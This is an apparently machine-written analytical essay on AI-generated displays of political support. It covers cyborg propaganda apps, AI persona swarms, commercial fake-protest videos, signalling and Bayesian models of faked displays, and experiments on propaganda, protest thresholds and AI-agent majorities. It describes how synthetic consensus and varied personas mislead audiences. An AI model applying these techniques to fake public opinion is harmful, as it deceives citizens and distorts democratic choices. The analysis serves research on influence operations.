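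### Real supporters with AI-written posts

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people publish AI-written posts from their own accounts. An organiser chooses a message, such as opposition to a tax bill. Software rewrites it in thousands of versions, each suited to one participant's background and usual style, and sends the drafts to participants through an app. Each participant approves their draft and posts it. The system then tracks which versions do well and adjusts the next round.

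The coordination is hard to detect because every account belongs to a real person and no two posts are alike. Participants may well agree with every word they post, but hiding the organiser deceives readers into thinking that many people reached the same opinion independently. Kunst and colleagues also give a case for such apps, which could help people who write poorly, or dissidents who want to speak all at once so that the police cannot pick out the first. They doubt that the commercial versions work this way, because these conceal who gives the directions and encourage users to approve drafts quickly.

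Generative AI can write thousands of messages with little effort, but finding thousands of volunteers to post them is still hard. Some campaigns therefore ask users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours, which raises privacy problems. A government with many employees has an easier solution. The Nicaraguan officials who took attendance at the Managua rally could ask the same employees to post a message each, and use software to vary the wording. This is only a possibility, but it would make compelled support much harder to recognise. Like the rally, these posts would be evidence of the government's capacity, and better evidence than the same number of posts from invented people.

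Kunst and colleagues offer two main cases as evidence that the technique is in use. LogiVote, a platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, fits the definition closely because it writes unique comments for users to post under their own names. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, fits less well. Its leaked documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that profiles political targets and generates content for them, and they link the company to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. But the Hong Kong campaign predates today's chatbots, and profiling opponents is different from recruiting supporters. For other products, Kunst and colleagues rely on marketing material, which they treat as a record of the capabilities sellers claim.

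### What swarms would add

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, describes a system of AI personas that would need little human supervision. The personas would keep their identities and memories for months and work across several platforms. They could map a social network to find receptive communities and write in each community's slang. They could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that got the best response and repeat the process far faster than a human team.

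The main risk the article identifies for displays of support is synthetic consensus, in which personas could plant the same opinion in communities that rarely talk to each other and "like" it wherever it appeared. Someone who then saw the opinion among both left-wing students and conservative farmers would reasonably think it was widespread, because people usually treat agreement between independent sources as strong evidence. The sources in a swarm are not independent, so the article's proposed defences are based on signs of coordination rather than on whether individual posts are true.

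Most of this is a forecast. The article calls its account of the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms reward content, and it says that growing public scepticism may limit the harms. It reports that deepfakes and fabricated news outlets already appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and that language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, but neither case involved thousands of personas acting together.

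Schroeder and Badji use a scale of four levels. At level one, people use AI to write or translate messages. At level two, they run a set of synthetic personas themselves. At level three, the software adjusts messages and targets based on the response, with less supervision, and at level four it also revises its own intermediate goals. The Indian captions belong at level one. The pro-Trump avatars look like level two, since clusters of accounts repeated the same script with different faces. But one account changed its avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos, which a Purdue University researcher thought might be an attempt to appeal to particular audiences. Outsiders cannot tell whether software made those changes in response to the view counts, which would put the account closer to level three.

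Schroeder and Badji expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms. They mention a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI, and a state-backed campaign elsewhere that published more articles after adopting it. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility in that campaign's articles. In the near term, AI will probably help governments that already employ propagandists produce more with the same staff.

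### Propaganda that admits to being artificial

AI-generated displays of support are not always meant to deceive, although descriptions of swarms and fake crowds assume they are. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had mostly expected deception and had prepared for deceptive videos of candidates, but they saw relatively few. In India, the researchers instead found many "soft fakes", which flatter a politician and are obviously artificial. Influencers depicted Prime Minister Narendra Modi with religious imagery or an exaggerated physique, and put his face on a dancing rapper.

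The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said he deliberately made one such image "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph. He said viewers who accept the message "do not care whether the image is real". Candidates also authorised realistic clones of themselves, for example to dub a speech into other languages. The researchers call these "auth fakes", because the politician endorses the message but the performance is synthetic.

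The creators' reasons were partly practical. A deceptive video of a politician could bring a defamation charge, and one influencer had become more careful after an arrest. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm and a popular Instagram page, said that nobody in a small industry would hire someone caught doing something shady. Neither risk does much to deter people who post anonymously or operate from abroad. The interviews are also biased, because creators have reason to present themselves to researchers as honest, and were limited to creators in India.

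In Taiwan, the worry was more about the quantity of posts. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the flood of posts around the election to a denial-of-service attack, in which a website receives so many requests that nobody else can use it. King, Pan and Roberts found something similar in China. Friendly posts can serve a government by taking up space, whether or not anyone believes them.

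Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, found similar variation in a wider comparison. They conducted 93 interviews about Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, all countries where they consider democracy to be weakening. How political elites used generative AI depended more on local political, economic and social conditions than on what the technology could do. Elites mostly adapted methods they already had, such as bots and crudely edited videos. So a government that already bused people to rallies may well keep doing so, and add AI to any online operation it already had.

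### Who made it?

To learn about a regime from a synthetic display, observers have to know whether the regime or its backers made it. Most makers do not identify themselves, but the source is occasionally obvious. In the months before the 2024 European elections, the German politician Maximilian Krah, of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), posted AI imagery of staged nationalist demonstrations on his own TikTok account. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025) counted over 1.3 million views across 28 videos with AI-generated thumbnails.

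Several groups seem to produce the Traoré material. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute of the US Defense Department, says that Traoré's two brothers, who lead the government's work on communications and the digital economy, direct the campaign with support from Russian advisers. CDD West Africa, a think tank, examined 982 posts related to Russia and its military contractors and found signs of coordination, with Russian outlets supplying stories that others repackaged as local news. A US institute has an interest in stressing Russia's role, but the two accounts are consistent with each other.

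Other makers appear to be volunteers. Paul Mucheke Wangechi, a Kenyan digital marketer, runs the YouTube channel The Sahel Informer and described himself to New Lines as "just an African crusader". Others are motivated by money, and several of the accounts New Lines examined sold courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

Much of the material comes from outside Burkina Faso. ISS African Futures' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* reports that the largest numbers of posts promoting the Traoré myth often originate abroad, though it gives no count. Dubawa traced 23 recent videos on nine YouTube channels to various places in Africa and the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a sudden influx of Traoré posts in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands, and later in Indonesia, where few people can influence whether he stays in power.

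However, location is weak evidence of who is responsible. The account owner who spoke to Maldita.es explained that people in countries where TikTok doesn't pay creators can make an account look American. A pro-Traoré channel that appears to be in the United States might therefore belong to an emigrant, a Russian contractor or someone elsewhere who wants TikTok's payments. Networks that oppose the Sahel's military governments are also hard to attribute. allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* reports that Facebook's data placed most of the pages in one such network in Côte d'Ivoire, but that a regional expert still saw no way to attribute it with certainty.

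Platforms have better information than outsiders because they can see logins and payments. TikTok reviewed the 304 pro-Trump accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the owners were spammers chasing engagement and began removing the accounts. The Republican National Committee denied involvement. TikTok's explanation is plausible, given the bad spelling and recycled scripts, but the company didn't publish its evidence. A contractor paid by a political donor might also leave similar traces.

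Commercial makers of these videos choose subjects that attract attention, whatever the politics. According to Maldita.es, they aim either to sell the account or to reach 10,000 followers, the point at which TikTok starts paying eligible accounts for longer videos. The account owner it interviewed put the income at roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month and picked countries from the news. Within a few hours, one account posted videos supporting both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election. Maldita.es had earlier analysed ten similar accounts that supported the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. A flood of such videos is therefore a sign of interest in a subject, but the account that backed both Chilean candidates shows that it is poor evidence of support.

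In Europe, many of the AI-generated crowds of 2026 were shown protesting against governments. In January, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that AI videos of farmers were multiplying during real protests against a trade agreement with South America, and noted that viral clips can earn money. In September, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) cited experts who thought a new wave of TikTok videos was meant to "amplify societal polarisation". Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, a German summary of fact-checks, lists Berlin among the cities with invented protests and says that several of the German clips had pro-AfD messages. An AfD supporter could have made them, but so could a foreign government or someone seeking views.

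An account's creator and its eventual user may also be different people. Polskie Radio describes a TikTok channel on which AI-generated young women called for Poland to leave the European Union. The account dated from May 2023 and took its current name only in December 2025. Before that, it had probably belonged to an English speaker who posted entertainment, and the old videos were still on the channel.

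## What happens to a signal that anyone can fake

### When a weak regime can afford the display

A display separates strong regimes from weak ones only if a weak regime would lose by copying it. In the rally example, looking strong added 5 to a regime's payoff, while holding the rally subtracted 2 for a strong regime and 8 for a weak one. Now suppose the display is a flood of AI-written comments, which subtracts 0.1 for either regime. While audiences still take such comments as a sign of strength, both regimes gain 4.9 by posting them, so both do.

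Once audiences realize that any regime can fake supportive comments, the reward for posting them shrinks. If 40 percent of regimes are strong and every regime posts, the comments don't change a sensible reader's estimate of a 0.40 chance that the regime is strong. Assume that the reward is proportional to that chance, so that posting now yields 0.40 × 5 = 2. If people take silence as proof of weakness, staying silent yields nothing. Both strong and weak regimes therefore keep posting, for a net gain of 1.9 each. The weak regime is better off than before, when it got 0, but the strong regime is worse off, because its rally used to net 3.

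The strong regime can go back to the rally, since 3 is still more than 1.9, but only if people can tell a real rally from a generated one. If they can't, a weak regime can generate one for 0.1, and the strong regime has spent 2 for nothing.

Besides the effort of making a fake display, a regime may also suffer if it is caught. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) observe that many of a regime's strongest supporters expect free and fair elections, so the regime has good reason to hide fraud. A fake crowd, if exposed, could alienate the same people. But if exposure would lose the regime 8 units and posting gains it 2, a 10 percent chance of exposure adds an expected loss of only 0.8, which is less than the gain. A regime can also lower the risk by blaming anonymous clips on overeager fans.

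### What a display is worth as evidence

Real regimes don't all behave alike. Some strong ones don't bother with displays, and some weak ones can't organise even a cheap one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, covers these mixed cases. Suppose again that the chance of a regime being strong is 0.40 before anyone sees anything, and that strong regimes stage displays 90 percent of the time. If weak regimes do so only 20 percent of the time, then after a display

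P(strong) = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

Easy fabrication might raise the weak regimes' rate to 85 percent. Out of 100 regimes, 40 of them strong, that would be 51 of the 60 weak ones.

| | Strong regimes | Weak regimes | Chance that such a regime is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, weak regimes at 20% | 36 | 12 | 0.75 |
| No display, weak regimes at 20% | 4 | 48 | 0.08 |
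| Display, weak regimes at 85% | 36 | 51 | 0.41 |
| No display, weak regimes at 85% | 4 | 9 | 0.31 |

A display used to raise belief that a regime is strong from 0.40 to 0.75, but now it barely raises it. The absence of a display used to be strong evidence of weakness and is now only weak evidence. Strong regimes can't fix this by staging more displays. Even if they staged one every time, a display would raise belief only to 0.44, because the increase depends on how much more often strong regimes stage displays than weak ones do.

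Displays can't raise the average belief among people who know the right rates. It is 0.40 in both halves of the table, since the losses of regimes without a display offset the gains of regimes with one. Little (2012), in *Elections, Fraud, and Election Monitoring in the Shadow of Revolution*, reached a similar result for rigged elections. Citizens in that model discount the fraud they expect, so the average protest is as large, and a revolution as likely, as if the ruler could not cheat.

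### Audiences that don't discount

Some people will keep using the old rates. If half the audience does, belief after a display is 0.75 in one half and 0.41 in the other, which averages about 0.58, though nobody holds that average view. The country is split between people the display impressed and people it did not, and each group may misjudge the other's size.

The people who shrugged may still change their behaviour. Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, models a government whose true performance is θ and which exaggerates it by m, so that citizens see θ + m. Each citizen chooses how much support to show, and wants to match both the government's real performance and what other citizens do. The weight on matching others is λ, between 0 and 1. A share ε of citizens is credulous and takes θ + m at face value. The rest know about the exaggeration, but they also know that the credulous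 will act on it. They end up behaving as if they believed this fraction of it:

r = λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

If people don't care what others do, λ is 0 and so is r. If λ is 0.9 and only one citizen in ten is credulous, r is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. Nine in ten citizens know that the government is exaggerating and still act as though nearly half the exaggeration were true. As λ approaches 1, their behavior approaches that of the credulous. The informed adjust to the credulous, rather than the reverse, because the credulous don't know about the lie.

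In an extension of the model, nobody is credulous, but some people wrongly think that others are. The result is much the same if people care enough about matching one another. A clip that fools no one could therefore change how people behave in public if enough of them think it fooled their neighbours.

Little supports the assumption that some people are credulous with laboratory experiments in which subjects tended to believe others who had an obvious reason to mislead them. The weight people put on matching others is harder to determine. Little speculates that it is higher where people risk punishment for not conforming, but the model doesn't specify which institutions raise it.

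### Why keep faking

A regime may keep faking because stopping would look bad. In the lower half of the table, a display raises belief by only about 0.1, from 0.31 to 0.41. If full belief is worth 5 to the regime, that gain is worth roughly 0.5, while the comments cost 0.1. Little (2014), in *Fraud and Monitoring in Non-competitive Elections*, describes the same problem for elections. Everyone expects fraud and discounts the result, so an honest incumbent would appear weak. Little uses this to explain why rulers invite election monitors and then cheat anyway. Monitoring makes fraud more visible, so rulers commit less of it and save money while looking as popular as before. That saving is much smaller for a ruler whose fakes are nearly free.

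Disappointing an audience can damage a regime even when power isn't at stake. In The American Prospect (2011), Little noted that Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia, was never in danger of losing control of the Duma in that year's Russian parliamentary election. The result still seemed to change beliefs about how long the regime would last.

Cheaper exaggeration can leave the regime worse off. Suppose that everyone in the 2017 model knows the government exaggerates, and that an exaggeration of m costs km²/2. The government raises m until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at m = 1/k. If AI cuts k from 1 to 0.1, m rises from 1 to 10. Citizens then subtract 10 instead of 1, so the government looks no better, but its cost rises from 0.5 to 5. The quadratic cost is only an illustration, and a real government would run out of readers before its exaggeration grew tenfold.

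Pooling can also protect a weak regime without deceiving anyone. Suppose citizens know how often weak and strong regimes stage displays, and protest only if they put the chance that the regime is strong below 0.35. When weak regimes rarely stage displays, 48 of the 60 weak ones show nothing. Citizens put the chance that such a regime is strong at 0.08, so they protest. Once displays are easy to stage, 51 weak regimes and 36 strong ones stage them. Citizens put the chance that any of these regimes is strong at 0.41, so they don't protest. Only nine weak regimes and four strong ones still face protests.

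Noise can also hurt a regime. If people protest whenever they see less than a 0.50 chance that the regime is strong, they now protest at 0.41, and the 36 strong regimes that were safe at 0.75 face protests too. Whether noise helps a regime therefore depends on how willing its citizens already were to protest.

A regime may protect itself better by sending different people different messages than by making one broadcast. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2021) study what information best protects a regime that falls if enough people attack it. They find that the best policy gives some people an accurate report of the regime's strength and others a slightly inflated one, and that any single public message does worse. AI personas could come closer to this policy than a television bulletin can, but the result assumes complete control over what people learn about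 the regime's strength, which no government has.

Economists have also asked whether more sources of information protect citizens. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models citizens who are unsure how well the regime could resist an uprising, and propaganda that makes it seem stronger than it is. If the number of sources grows and the cost of manipulating them grows too, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless information control has strong economies of scale. Hiring censors and commenters offers few such economies, but a language model's ten-thousandth persona costs little more to write than its first. Generative AI may therefore bring about Edmond's exception, but only for sources the regime can reach, which don't include a friend's account of an empty square.

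The last reason is Wedeen's argument about Syria that a regime shows its capacity by making people repeat an obvious falsehood. Carter and Carter formalize this in a model where citizens are unsure how harshly the regime could repress them, so they can learn from absurd propaganda even though nobody believes it.

### Whether a software-made crowd shows capacity

On its own, a crowd generated by software is almost no evidence of a regime's strength. Making one doesn't require the chain of command that filled the square in Managua, and whoever made it may have no connection to the government.

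How a regime uses a fake clip can still be evidence of its strength. Suppose state television broadcasts an obviously generated crowd, officials share it under their own names, and no newspaper dares to say it is fake. Hundreds of people have then gone along with something they know to be false, where a weaker regime would have risked a refusal or a leak. If strong regimes can get this compliance 90 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, observing it raises the probability that the regime is strong back up to 0.75.

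A better video generator doesn't help a regime show that it can compel obedience. If a clip is good enough to fool the newsreader, the newsreader's cooperation isn't evidence of obedience. A convincing fake might make a regime look popular, and a blatant one that everybody has to applaud might make it look powerful, but one clip can hardly do both for the same viewer. Anonymous comments are even weaker evidence that a regime can compel obedience, because readers can't see anyone being made to write them.

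### A measured case: job applications

Nobody has measured these changes in belief for regimes. The closest measurements come from hiring, where a written application used to be a signal because a good one took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model graded proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job.

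Before ChatGPT, a proposal graded one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal got better grades, and those with better grades were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same difference in grade was worth a price cut of only about $15, and grades no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish with five stars. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool had an average grade of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones freelancers had spent longest on got lower grades.

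The later results on completed jobs are based on 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 earlier. The drop is too large for the smaller sample to explain, but it is harder to rule out other changes on the website, where the average number of applications per job more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert also simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. They estimate that freelancers in the top fifth for ability would be hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

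More than a year after ChatGPT came out, employers were still paying $15 for a grade that had stopped predicting good work. They look somewhat like the half-adjusted audience with an average belief of 0.58, though some may just have liked a well-written proposal.

Making writing easier doesn't always make strong and weak senders harder to tell apart. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on the same website, weaker writers improved most with the AI tool, the pattern that leads to pooling. In the hiring and start-up experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright), access to ChatGPT made evaluators' errors 4 to 9 percent larger on average. But for applicants from countries where English isn't the main language, the tool helped experts more than novices, and evaluators judged them more accurately. Generative AI could also make displays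 more informative about regimes if governments that already run large propaganda offices gained much more from it than weak ones. Cheap commercial tools make that unlikely for a single video, but it is more plausible for a campaign lasting months.

When a signal weakens, audiences look for one that is harder to fake. Cowgill and colleagues found that evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6 to 9 percent. The recruiters in *Labor market signals* (2026) placed more value on good human-written letters once they learned that applicants were using language models.

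In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models applicants who can offer both a written application and something AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Because AI saves weaker applicants more effort, a slightly better application no longer sets a strong applicant apart. The strong applicant needs a much better application or a longer trial, and if that takes more effort than recognition is worth, everyone sends the same signals. Longer trials can prevent this, but some weak applicants may still pass as strong. For a regime, the closest equivalent to a work trial is a rally that independent reporters can walk through.

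In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model a signal that can be of any size. In their model, strong senders can distinguish themselves from weak ones even when AI is cheap, but they have to produce more. As the price of AI output falls towards zero, the volume they must produce grows without limit, and eventually standing out is no longer worthwhile. A regime that once looked popular with ten thousand friendly comments might need ten million, and readers would learn no more from them.

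The hiring evidence applies more to some displays of political support than to others. Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a proposal. That small effort was enough to make proposals informative, and software removed it. Pro-regime comments also take a minute or two each, so they are the most likely to lose their value as signals in the same way. Rallies are less likely to, because they require getting people to the square.

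Audiences for political displays will probably also adjust more slowly than employers. An employer finds out within days or weeks whether a freelancer was any good, and can trust proposals less next time. Citizens may not find out how strong a regime is until a crisis, which might come once in a generation. Citizens deciding whether to protest also have good reason to care what others will do, while employers have little reason to hire whomever other employers hire, so the freelance data can't show how much other people's choices matter.

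## Whether displays of support deter protest

### Ten citizens and their thresholds

A person who wants a government to fall may still not protest until others do. A person's protest threshold is the number of others they must see protesting before they join. Kuran uses the idea in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which gave those governments "an aura of invincibility", but opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

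In a group of ten citizens with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the citizen with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do. The citizen with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins, the next sees two and joins, and this continues until all ten are protesting.

Now suppose fake loyalists flood the town's online forum and bury one protester's posts, so everyone counts one protester too few. The first citizen still protests, but the second counts nobody and stays home. Everyone else needs a bigger crowd, so the cascade stops at one. If all the citizens know about the fakes and add the missing protester back, all ten protest again.

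People differ in how well they spot fakes, and the size of a protest depends on who is fooled. If only the citizen with a threshold of 5 fails to correct the count, the first five citizens protest, but that citizen counts only four of them and stays home, as does everyone with a higher threshold. If only the citizen with a threshold of 9 fails to correct it, the protest loses one person.

In some versions of the model, people decide whether to protest based on how many others they expect to join. *COU 4*, a university teaching exercise based on Kuran's 1991 article, gives the example of someone in a group of 100 who wants to protest only if at least 75 members do. That person stays at home when expecting 73 others to protest and goes when expecting 75. At 74, either choice suits the person equally, because joining would bring the crowd to 75.

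If people act on how many others they expect to protest, fake loyalists can deter even citizens who see through them. Suppose all ten citizens correct for the fakes, but each thinks the other nine don't, and all must decide the night before. Each expects the cascade to stop after the first citizen, leaving one person in the square. That is enough to bring out the citizen with a threshold of 1, but the other eight stay at home.

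| What the ten citizens do about the fakes | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| There are no fakes | 10 |
| Nobody corrects for them | 1 |
| Everyone corrects for them | 10 |
| Everyone except the citizen with a threshold of 5 corrects for them | 5 |
| Everyone corrects for them but thinks nobody else does | 2 |

The example is fragile by design, because each citizen's decision depends on the one before. If three citizens had a threshold of 0 and the other seven had a threshold of 2, everyone would count at least two protesters even with the fakes, and all ten would protest. If nobody had a threshold of 0, nobody would protest, with or without the fakes.

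Kuran's 1989 model derives thresholds from the trade-off between reputation and honesty. Let S be the share of society that a person expects to side with the opposition. A person with private preference x, where 0 is the government's position and 1 the opposition's, sides with the opposition in public when

F(S) − f(1 − S) ≥ N(1 − x) − N(x)

The left side is how much better the opposition is than the government for the person's reputation, and the right side is how much more honest it would be for them to support the government. The right side is negative for opponents, so they will accept some damage to their reputation. For example, suppose the reputation gained from each camp equals its share of society, and N(y) = y/2. The condition then becomes S ≥ 3/4 − x/2. The fiercest opponent switches to the opposition if they expect a quarter of society to be on that side, someone in the middle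 needs half, and the government's most sincere supporter needs three quarters.

A display of support works by making the opposition look smaller. Kuran argues that a slight surge in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that looks unshakeable, and by the same logic a slight fall can prevent a revolution. The size of the change needed depends on people's thresholds for joining the opposition, which nobody can observe beforehand. Governments sometimes keep secret the information that would help people estimate them. A note in *Now out of Never* records that every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that its contents were not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

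The theory is also hard to refute because no one can observe people's thresholds. Anyone can explain afterward why a protest spread or fizzled out by assuming that thresholds were low or high. Researchers have therefore used experiments to test parts of the theory, mostly by changing what people read or believe and then asking whether they would protest.

### Crude propaganda and willingness to protest

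In one of these experiments, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website in April 2016 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a state news editor's poem idolising Xi Jinping, next to a photograph of a slogan pledging state television's loyalty to the Party. A second read a state media editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal. A third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which many people in China had ridiculed. The control group read nothing.

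Everyone then answered questions about the country, the government, the campaign against corruption, state propaganda and whether they would like to move abroad. Huang added the answers together into a five-point index. The last political question was about willingness to join a protest, which Huang called a "collective walk", a code word Chinese internet users understand.

| Message | Change in opinion index (5-point range) | Change in willingness to protest (1-point range) |
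|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 | −0.067 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.203 | −0.084 |
| Gala report | −0.053 | −0.059 |
| All three together | −0.188 | −0.069 |

People who read propaganda thought worse of the regime and were also less willing to protest against it. Across the three messages, willingness fell by about 7 percent of the scale (margin of error roughly 1 to 12 percent). Yang and Zhu found a smaller effect for contradictory COVID messages, about 4 percent of their scale. Only the attack on Ren produced a statistically significant reduction on its own, though the other two messages fell just short.

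As in Huang's earlier survey of students, the pattern is hard to explain as people giving politically safe answers, because cautious participants would probably have praised the government, whereas these participants criticised it more. Huang did not ask them how strong they thought the state was, so the claim that the messages worked by signalling strength is an inference. The attack on Ren may have frightened people more directly, by reminding them what happens to critics.

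Of the three messages, the gala report is the most like a display of support, because it claims that a large majority approves of something. It hardly changed opinions of the regime, and it had the smallest effect on willingness to protest. Huang thinks the state's ability to get away with an obvious exaggeration still signalled power. The effect on willingness to protest was close to the limits of detection, so it is weak evidence.

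### What people think propaganda does to others

The ten citizens who each thought the others were fooled are an extreme case of presumed influence, the belief that propaganda sways other people, whether or not it sways oneself. Media researchers have documented such beliefs for decades, on topics from advertising to violent films.

In July and August 2018, researchers surveyed 895 Chinese internet users to test whether such beliefs affect willingness to protest. They showed four groups different pieces of state media and a fifth group nothing. The pieces were a one-minute video about China's achievements, an article on the generosity of its space programme, one calling China the world's largest democracy, and one claiming that the whole world was reading Xi's book. Participants answered questions about the regime and about joining a "collective walk", then estimated how an average person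 who had seen the same material would answer.

The propaganda raised participants' own support for the regime by 3.9 percentage points, after adjustment for their backgrounds and prior attitudes. It raised the support they attributed to an average person by 9.2 points. It did not change their own view of how well the government could keep order, but they thought it would improve an average person's view by 6.7 points. They also thought it would make an average person less willing to protest.

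Participants' own willingness to protest did not change overall. A statistical analysis separated the effect that ran through expectations about others from the rest. All four messages reduced willingness through these expectations. The articles about space and Xi's book also increased it directly, perhaps because praise of the country made people more willing to object to officials who let it down. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

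The evidence for the split is weaker than the experiment's other evidence. The experiment randomized who saw propaganda, but not what each person then expected of others, so an unmeasured trait could explain why those who expected less protest were also less willing to join one. Participants also reported their own willingness before estimating other people's, and may have based the estimate on it. The researchers ran the analysis in reverse to check for this and found no similar path. They also calculated that an unmeasured trait would have to be fairly strongly related to both answers to remove the result.

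The 2018 survey is therefore clearer evidence for presumed influence than for deterrence. Its propaganda was more polished than the poem or the attack on Ren, which may be why it did not reduce willingness to protest overall. A cleaner test would directly change people's beliefs about one another, as researchers have done in Russia and Hong Kong.

### Perceived popularity in Russia

Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, ran experiments in four Russian surveys. Varying what respondents read about Vladimir Putin's popularity changed how many said they supported him. To check whether respondents were just giving the safe answer, the researchers also used list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Only one group's list includes the sensitive item, so they could estimate support by comparing the groups, without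 anyone revealing their own view. The changes in support appeared genuine.

In the example of the ten citizens, fake loyalists reduce protest only by changing what people believe about one another's views. If seeming popular makes a leader more popular, the fakes can also reduce protest by turning some opponents into supporters, who may keep their new opinion even if they later spot the fakes.

In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?* (2022), Henry Hale studied a much larger shift, the surge in Putin's approval rating after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Using a survey that interviewed the same people before and after the annexation, Hale argues that the surge was at least partly insincere, because some people who did not approve of Putin said they did once approval seemed expected.

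The two studies are compatible, since a popularity figure in a survey puts less pressure on people than a wave of national enthusiasm does. In both, apparent support led people to declare more support. Neither study measured protest, and people who approve of a president can still demonstrate against a rise in the pension age.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the threshold model, people become more willing to protest as they expect more company. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong. Before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, they asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random group of these students what their fellow students were planning. Afterwards, they asked the students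 whether they had gone.

Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they expected became less likely to march, and those who learned it would be lower became more likely to. If the same were true everywhere, a government that made its opponents look few would cause more of them to protest.

One explanation is that the students thought the march needed a certain number of people to succeed, so each extra marcher made the others less necessary. Kuran's citizens join a protest once enough others have, but such a student would join only if few enough others did. For example, someone who will march only if fewer than 1,000 others are going may stay at home after hearing that 5,000 have promised to. If fake loyalists hid 4,500 of them, so that only 500 seemed to be going, this person would march.

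The risk of punishment probably determines which pattern prevails. At the time, Hong Kong allowed the July march and seldom punished people for joining it, so marchers did not need a crowd for protection. Where police arrest or shoot protesters, a crowd lowers the danger to each person in it, and a small protest may achieve nothing except to let police identify those who joined. Both motives can be present at once, and their balance may shift as a protest grows. A citizen of a repressive state might need 1,000 others to feel safe but think a crowd of 100,000 is large enough without them.

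This explanation fits the difference between China and Hong Kong, but the studies were not designed to test it, and their methods differ. Cantoni and colleagues gave students true information about a real march the next day and asked who had attended, whereas the Chinese surveys asked about a hypothetical "collective walk". The Hong Kong result is better evidence of what people do, but the Chinese results come from the kind of regime that most needs to deter protest. For regimes between these extremes, where protesters risk a fine or a lost job, it is unclear whether a display would deter protest or encourage it.

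### Majorities made of AI agents

AI personas can themselves form a false majority. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people from Britain and the United States in group chats with three AI agents. Each person discussed a factual statement in one chat and a question of values, such as a policy preference, in another. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50, and also their confidence, before each chat and throughout its four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent dissented while two agreed with the participant. In a third, the two agreeing agents switched to the opposing side one after the other.

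On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most. The difference from the condition in which the agents changed sides gradually was medium to large by the usual standards. On questions of values, opinions moved less and the three conditions differed less consistently. Whether a government deserves support is largely a question of values, but how many people support it is a question of fact. If the pattern carries over, an AI majority should change people's own opinions less easily than their estimates of public opinion, which thresholds depend on.

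Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, inferred that they were coordinating, and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and found the lone dissenter more independent. When agents converted gradually, some participants became more confident, as though evidence were accumulating, while others suspected that someone had arranged it. A regime that used identical loyalists could therefore strengthen the opposition it wanted to discourage. Researchers fear AI swarms that would vary their personas to avoid this.

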